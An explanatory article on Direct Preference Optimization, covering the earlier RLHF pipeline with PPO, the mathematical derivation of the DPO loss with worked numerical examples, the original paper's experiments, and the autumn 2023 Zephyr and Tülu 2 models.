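# Direct Preference Optimization in open chat models: what it achieved and where it falls short

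## How chat models were trained before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that commercial laboratories used to turn raw language models into assistants. DPO needs only a classification loss, and from autumn 2023 small teams used it to build freely downloadable chat models that scored close to commercial ones on the benchmarks of the time. The earlier procedure has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

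### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous corpus of text, much of it from the web. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the model in training, viewed as this distribution over answers.

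Pretraining does not favor answering a question over any other plausible continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. Its first example was "increasing the money supply", and the other two were longer versions of the same phrase. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. Yet the two models were not far apart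 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B scored 52.1.

The further training in Vicuna's case was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The sum runs over only the answer's tokens $y_j$. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, for instance, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) masked out the user's text so that the model would learn to write replies, not prompts. SFT can work with surprisingly little data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. In *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's next family of models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that a small, clean set gave better results than millions of third-party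 examples.

Training a model to imitate demonstrations has limits, though. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, noted that the SFT loss does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. The loss also pushes the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. People must also write the demonstrations, and they often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. When Touvron and colleagues inspected 180 examples, they found that their SFT model's answers were often competitive with those written by annotators, so they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them.

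### The reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons between answers. A labeler reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ together form a preference pair.

To turn such choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that labelers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

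$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say the first answer has a score of 1.5 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so labelers should choose the first answer about 73 times in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73, because only the gap matters (the derivation of DPO depends on this).

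Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the second stage of RLHF trains a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate them. Developers typically take the SFT model, remove the layer that predicts tokens and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

With the scores above, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeler picks the first answer and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeler picks the second. In the second case, the training step moves the two scores closer together by more than it would have moved them apart in the first.

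For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts from about 40 contractors. To save labor, they had each contractor rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time. This is about as much as one could hope for, since labelers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Accuracy depends heavily on how close the two answers are. On Meta's own test set, the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when annotators had rated it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

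### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

In the third stage, the policy generates answers and is trained to favor those that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only estimates human preferences, too much optimization against it makes the answers worse. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They optimized several policies against the same reward model to different degrees, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, quality fell while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

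The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, the penalty on that answer is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$, which reduces a reward of 1.5 to 1.2. The penalty keeps answers similar to those on which the reward model is reliable. It also makes the policy less likely to collapse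 onto one high-scoring answer.

### PPO and what it costs

An optimizer cannot follow the gradient of this objective directly, because writing an answer means drawing discrete tokens at random. Hence reinforcement learning, and in the classic pipeline the algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). One round of it goes roughly like this:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
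2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. A value model, or critic, estimates at each token how much reward the answer will go on to earn. Comparing this estimate with the actual outcome gives each token an advantage: how much better or worse than expected things went.
4. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A second update improves the value model's estimates.

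PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the token's probability has risen by a set fraction, which was 20% in Touvron and colleagues' runs. After the update, the policy generates new answers, because the old ones no longer reflect what it would produce.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that labelers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

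Few others could afford to train with PPO, which holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The policy and the value model are being trained, so each also needs memory for gradients and optimizer state. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the total at 40 bytes per parameter, compared with 20 for DPO. At that rate, PPO needs about 280 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated about 220 gigabytes for Llama 7B with one sample at a time, and put PPO's needs at more than three times those of SFT. Their GPUs had 80 gigabytes each. They did not run full PPO, citing its "extreme cost", and instead trained small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA).

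PPO is also slow because the policy has to generate its own answers one token at a time, while SFT processes all the tokens of a known answer at once. In the LoRA runs of Santacroce and colleagues, inference took 17.23 seconds per sample and the parameter update took 1.52. Touvron and colleagues had split their models' weights across many GPUs, which suited training but made generation about 20 times slower until they gathered the weights on each machine beforehand. Even then, one PPO iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and they ran 200 to 400 iterations. Newer systems seem to divide the time more evenly between generation and updates. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a 582-second PPO step in which generation took 181 seconds and updating the additional value model took nearly as long, at 151 seconds.

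PPO was also hard to get working, which was perhaps a worse problem than its cost and memory use. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, described PPO on language models as sensitive to its settings and prone to repeated failure, partly because the reward arrives only when an answer is complete. A team that got a bad result had to work out whether the reward model, the value model, the penalty or the code was to blame. Santacroce and colleagues found that their PPO models often learned to repeat their own answers on questions from the StackExchange forums. Across four datasets, with GPT-4 as judge, LoRA-PPO won 50.7% of its comparisons on average and plain SFT won 48.6%, a small gain for so much added complexity. Their variant that shared one base model among the four roles won 55.5%.

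### Open chat models in mid-2023

Most teams outside the large companies therefore stopped after SFT and got their examples from commercial models. Training on a stronger model's outputs is known as distillation. Alpaca, from Stanford, was trained on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Vicuna on conversations that users had shared on the site ShareGPT. In June 2023, Wang and colleagues compared a dozen open instruction datasets but left out reinforcement learning because open resources for it were still rare. On average, the best model they tested in each evaluation reached 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's.

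Researchers disagreed about whether distillation closed the gap with proprietary models or only hid it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that imitation improved a model's style and its adherence to instructions but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and that crowd workers had trouble noticing the difference.

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, was the main exception. Meta's annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, and its researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They produced five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth, they used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward. After that, they added PPO on top. Each round needed new comparisons of the latest model's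 answers, because a reward model loses accuracy when the answers it scores stop resembling its training data. Touvron and colleagues described the work as several months of research with "significant computational and annotation resources", so a university group could hardly repeat it, even though it could download the finished model.

### How MT-Bench and AlpacaEval keep score

Two benchmarks from 2023 became the usual way to evaluate open chat models. Both use a language model, which has its own biases, in place of human raters.

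MT-Bench comes from the same paper by Zheng and colleagues that compared LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Every question has two turns. For example, one question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the final score is the mean over all 160 replies. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe the benchmark as having 160 questions, but 160 is the number of turns.

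AlpacaEval measures a model's win rate against a fixed baseline on 805 single-turn prompts drawn from five earlier test sets. For each prompt, a judge model (GPT-4 in the scores below) compares the two answers, presented in random order, and picks the better one. Two identical answers count as half a win. AlpacaEval's documentation lists text-davinci-003 as the baseline in the original version and GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable.

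The table shows win rates from 2023 on the original version of AlpacaEval. The LLaMA and Alpaca scores are from Zheng and colleagues, and the others are from Tunstall and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training after pretraining | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 13B | none | 2.61 | – |
| Alpaca | 13B | SFT, distilled | 4.53 | – |
| Falcon-Instruct | 40B | SFT, distilled | 5.17 | 45.7 |
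| Guanaco | 65B | SFT | 6.41 | 71.8 |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 33B | SFT, distilled | 7.12 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3 |

SFT alone improved these scores substantially. Zheng and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 with only about 3,000 conversations, while its MMLU score rose by just two points. The effect of RLHF is harder to isolate. Llama 2-Chat scored higher than Vicuna on AlpacaEval but lower on MT-Bench, despite having twice as many parameters and using more than a million human comparisons. The two models also differ in their base model and SFT data, so the table doesn't show how much preference training alone would add to a small open model.

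## May 2023: the derivation of DPO and its first tests

A group at Stanford University released DPO on May 29, 2023 (Lambert, *Life after DPO*, 2024), and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year. Rafailov and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty, and changed only how to optimize it. This objective has an exact mathematical solution. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, but it links every reward function to one best policy, and that link is enough to train a policy directly on preference pairs.

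### The best policy for a given reward

Take the RLHF objective for a single prompt $x$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers, so it can go inside the same expectation as the reward. With the logarithm of the ratio split into a difference, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward then merges with the reference model's term into one logarithm:

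$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between two distributions. The trouble is the product in the second logarithm, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that the results no longer sum to 1. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes this:

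$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}]-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, we only need to minimize the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore $\pi^{*}$, the reference model reweighted to favor answers with a high reward.

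Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The table gives the optimal policy for three values of $\beta$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a tiny $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, even though the reference model rarely gives that answer. At $\beta=0.1$, answer B is slightly more likely than answer C, because C's higher reward doesn't quite make up for starting at a third of B's probability.

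The derivation requires a reference model that gives every answer a nonzero probability. Language models do this in principle, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) cautions that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

The formula is impractical to compute for a real prompt because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. This is why RLHF uses PPO to approach the optimum by trial and error.

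### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

For answer C at $\beta=0.1$, the first term is $0.1\times\log(0.343/0.1)\approx 0.123$. The partition function is 2.154, so the second term is $0.1\times\log 2.154\approx 0.077$. The two terms add up to the reward of 0.2.

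The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. With $\rho^{*}(y)$ standing for the ratio $\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the result is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^{*}(y_w)-\beta\log\rho^{*}(y_l)\big).$$

The probability of a human preference now depends only on quantities that a language model can compute. What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and adjust its parameters until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible:

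$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss from the classic pipeline with one substitution. In place of a separate network's score stands the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The same substitution works when labelers rank several answers, as they did for InstructGPT. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, and $Z(x)$ cancels there too, though practitioners rarely use this version.

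To compute the loss for a pair of answers, a program runs both through the policy and the reference model and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. The policy never has to generate an answer during training. According to *RLHF progress*, a late 2023 article in the Interconnects newsletter, adding DPO to existing training software takes four to six lines of code. DPO uses only two models, compared with PPO's four. Because the reference model is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and need not keep it in memory during training. This halves peak memory use, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

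A less visible difference from PPO is how DPO uses the reference model. RLHF applies the KL penalty to answers the policy has just written, whereas DPO uses the reference model only on the answers in the dataset and has no term that measures how far the policy has drifted on anything else. This makes no difference in the ideal case of the derivation, but real training can break the conditions that the equivalence needs. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point to networks that cannot represent every distribution, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point to poor reference models.

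### The gradient, with numbers

Write $u$ for the margin, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they vanish from the gradient of $u$, leaving

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

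(The appendix of the DPO paper prints the two answers inside the weight in the wrong order. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from an online course on RLHF, has the signs right.)

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes scale with the weight, which is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly therefore contributes much more than one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

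Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so it is about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer. Training starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and so is the margin. The loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with this loss and weight, whichever answer the reference model favors.

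After some training, the policy's log-probabilities have moved to −38 and −46:

| Answer | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −46 | −8 | −0.8 |

The margin is $0.2-(-0.8)=1.0$. The implied probability that a labeler prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(1.0)\approx 0.731$, the loss has fallen to 0.313, and the weight has fallen to 0.269. If the policy had moved just as far in the wrong direction, to a margin of −1.0, the loss would be 1.313 and the weight 0.731.

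Most of the margin here comes from the rejected answer, which has become about 3,000 times less likely, while the chosen one has become only about seven times more likely. The loss depends only on this margin, a property that later caused trouble. Log-probabilities of −42 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.313, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than at the start.

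The example also shows how $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves without an explicit penalty. With $\beta=0.5$, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 5.0 and a weight of 0.007, so this pair would hardly affect training. A margin of 1.0 would require the two log-ratios to differ by only 2, compared with 10 at $\beta=0.1$. With a larger $\beta$, smaller changes to the policy are enough to make the loss small, which matches the role of $\beta$ in the original objective.

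A simpler loss than DPO's could also raise the chosen answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues tried one, called "unlikelihood", with a fixed coefficient and no reference model. On Reddit posts, the trained model wrote a word or a short phrase and then repeated "when" until it ran out of space. They attributed the collapse to minimizing a likelihood without constraint. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. In DPO, the weight on each pair of answers shrinks as the margin between them grows.

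Other groups were working on similar shortcuts. Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback (SLiC-HF) came out slightly earlier than DPO, and Lambert says it failed to catch on because of a mixture of luck and effectiveness. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its loss as having two terms. One applies until the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed amount, and the other keeps a good answer likely. The survey also covers RRHF, which still needs a reward model to rank the candidate answers, and PRO, which trains on human rankings of several answers. None of these three losses compares the policy with a reference model. DPO's reference term connects it to the RLHF objective and keeps the loss from rewarding the policy for preferences the reference model already had.

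### "Secretly a reward model"

The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is a precise claim that addresses a worry about the substitution. An ordinary reward model can in principle give any answer any score, so restricting rewards to the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ might exclude some human preferences that such a model could express.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that it excludes none. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Equivalent rewards have two properties in common:

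- They predict the same preferences, because the shift cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference.
- They have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. The shift multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and that factor disappears when the weights are divided by their sum.

Preference data therefore cannot be used to distinguish between equivalent rewards, but training a policy requires finding only one reward in the right class.

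Theorem 1 of the paper states that every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward $r$, finds its optimal policy $\pi^{*}$, and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from $r$. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to $r$, and by the formula for the reward it equals $\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the three-answer example at $\beta=0.1$, the rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2 become about −0.077, 0.023 and 0.123, which are still 0.1 apart.

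Each class also contains exactly one such reward. If there were two, differing by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would be the other's multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both sets of probabilities must sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero. The DPO form in effect picks the member of the class whose partition function equals 1. The optimal policy for that reward is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, with no further computation needed.

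DPO fits a reward model to the preference pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry likelihood as RLHF. The optimal policy for that reward is the network being trained, so no separate reinforcement learning step is needed. Lambert notes that people often misunderstand this and think the loss only trains a policy. A finished DPO model and its reference model can therefore score answers from any source. The score is $\beta$ times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the DPO model and its log-probability under the reference model.

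Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to suggest why PPO is unstable. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward does not change the best policy, but without such a correction the gradient estimates can have high variance. PPO can learn a value function to serve as the correction, but this function is also difficult to optimize. Other projects had subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating $Z(x)$ from a single sample. The DPO form already includes the correction. This argument is about the objective, so experiments were still needed to show that DPO works.

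### A test with a known reward

The first experiment used a task in which the true reward was available. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on IMDb movie reviews, was given the first two to eight tokens of a review to continue with positive sentiment. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with an existing sentiment classifier instead of human judgments. This gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

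A method can gain reward by drifting further from the reference model, so comparing rewards alone would mean little. The researchers varied the setting that controls drift across 22 training runs, using $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a frontier, which shows the highest reward each method reached at a given divergence.

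DPO had the best frontier by a wide margin, with more reward than PPO at every KL value. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores during training. This second comparison is the most informative in the experiment because it rules out errors in PPO's reward model. PPO got the reward directly while DPO had to infer it from pairs, so PPO's deficit must have come from the optimization.

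It is harder to say how much of that deficit is due to PPO in general. Rafailov and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf PPO implementation and one they had modified and tuned further, and DPO beat both. But the experiment used one small model writing short texts, with preferences from a classifier whose judgments were always consistent. That made it a good test of whether DPO optimizes the objective it was derived from, but it gave little indication of how DPO would cope with inconsistent human labels.

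### Summaries of Reddit posts

The test on human preferences used the Reddit summarization task and the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. A different SFT model had generated the labeled summaries, so DPO trained only on text that its own policy had not produced.

GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones in the test set. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. At high temperatures PPO's summaries could be as poor as those of the original GPT-J, while the quality of DPO's fell much less. Further SFT on the chosen summaries hardly improved on the starting model, so the rejected summaries evidently carried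 useful information.

DPO also had a higher win rate than Best of N, a strong but slow baseline that does not train the policy further. Best of N samples $N$ answers to each prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned $\beta$, which they set to 0.5 for this task and 0.1 elsewhere, so they thought the results might understate what DPO could do.

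A four-point lead according to GPT-4 is weak evidence, so the researchers also checked it with people. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, compared summaries from three systems with those of PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. GPT-4 judged the same matchups using two prompts, one with coverage of the important points as the only criterion and the other with concision added.

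| System compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Wins, human (%) | Wins, GPT-4 with concise prompt (%) | Wins, GPT-4 with simple prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58 | 54 | 47 |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43 | 32 | 27 |
| PPO, temperature 1.0 | 199 | 17 | 12 | 13 |

The volunteers preferred DPO in 58% of judgments. The margin of error is about six points either way if the judgments are treated as independent, and somewhat larger in reality because two people judged each pair of summaries. DPO's lead is probably real but could be small. The volunteers agreed with each other on 65% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with them (67%).

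With the simple prompt, DPO won only 47% of GPT-4's comparisons with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that this prompt led GPT-4 to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise prompt for their main results, a choice the human votes support. Still, changing the wording reversed the winner, which is a reason for caution about small differences in any win rate from a model judge.

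The two Reddit-trained policies then summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. Against the summaries supplied with the dataset, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26% at temperature 0. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models lost most of the time, as one might expect on text so different from their training data. DPO kept its advantage even though PPO had also trained on Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO cannot use.

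### Dialogue without a working PPO baseline

The experiment closest to a chat assistant used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, 170,000 conversations that each end in two candidate replies and a human preference. The test covered only conversations with a single exchange. There was no standard SFT model for this dataset, so Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by training the open model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies. They then trained that model further with DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's replies with the chosen replies in the test set.

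DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those replies. It did about as well as, or better than, Best of 128, and it reached its best performance fairly early in training.

The comparison has no direct PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available 6-billion-parameter Pythia model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but they could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, so it was not a useful baseline. Its failure suggests that open RLHF was still weak in spring 2023. They instead used Best of 128 as a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance", based on the summarization results and the fact that both methods optimize the same reward.

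Best of $N$ is a reasonable stand-in for PPO, since it had stopped improving at around 64 to 128 samples. But the paper includes no well-tuned PPO run on dialogue, and a proxy cannot show conclusively how DPO compares with one. Lambert's summary of later, better-controlled comparisons puts PPO and related methods slightly ahead of DPO.

The sample replies in the paper's appendix also show how limited these models were. Asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen reply was "11", which GPT-4 preferred and called correct. In another case, the DPO model answered a question about the American entry into World War II at length without mentioning Pearl Harbor, and GPT-4 rightly preferred the dataset's reply. Beating the chosen replies in this dataset was less of an achievement than it may sound, and GPT-4 could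 be wrong about simple facts when judging.

### What Rafailov and colleagues left open

The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the biggest Llama 2-Chat model, which Meta released two months later. Rafailov and colleagues listed larger models as future work. None of the tests involved multi-turn conversations or tasks such as coding and mathematics.

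They also asked how well a DPO policy performs on unfamiliar inputs, compared with one trained against a separate reward model. The results on news articles were encouraging, but they considered this only initial evidence. Throughout training, PPO uses a reward model to label new answers to new prompts. They suggested that a DPO model might similarly label its own answers to unlabeled prompts, but didn't test the idea. A later study cited by Yang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward generalizes considerably worse than an explicit reward model when the data change.

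The other open question was whether DPO suffers from the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues had observed in RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward is still estimated from limited data. In the dialogue experiment, the win rate fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether this was a form of over-optimization.

The paper's default settings were a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, reached gradually over the first 150 steps. Even so, DPO had little effect on open chat models for several months. Lambert recalls that other groups took until the autumn to find suitable data and settings, and in particular to discover how low the learning rate had to be.

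## Autumn 2023: Zephyr and Tülu 2 make DPO work for open chat models

In October 2023, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released Zephyr, the first chat model to draw wide attention to DPO. They did not change the loss from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper, published nearly five months earlier, but they had better preference data than earlier teams, a stronger pretrained model, and an unusually low learning rate. A month later the Allen Institute for AI copied their settings for Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2, and found that the recipe still worked at 70 billion parameters.

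### Why it took until autumn

In the summer of 2023, a team that wanted to try DPO on a general assistant had little preference data to train it on. The largest open dataset listed in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 118,263 human comparisons. According to Lambert, researchers generally accept that Anthropic's data are noisy. OpenAI had released 92,858 pairs, but they contained only summaries. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, supplied about 18,000 pairs.

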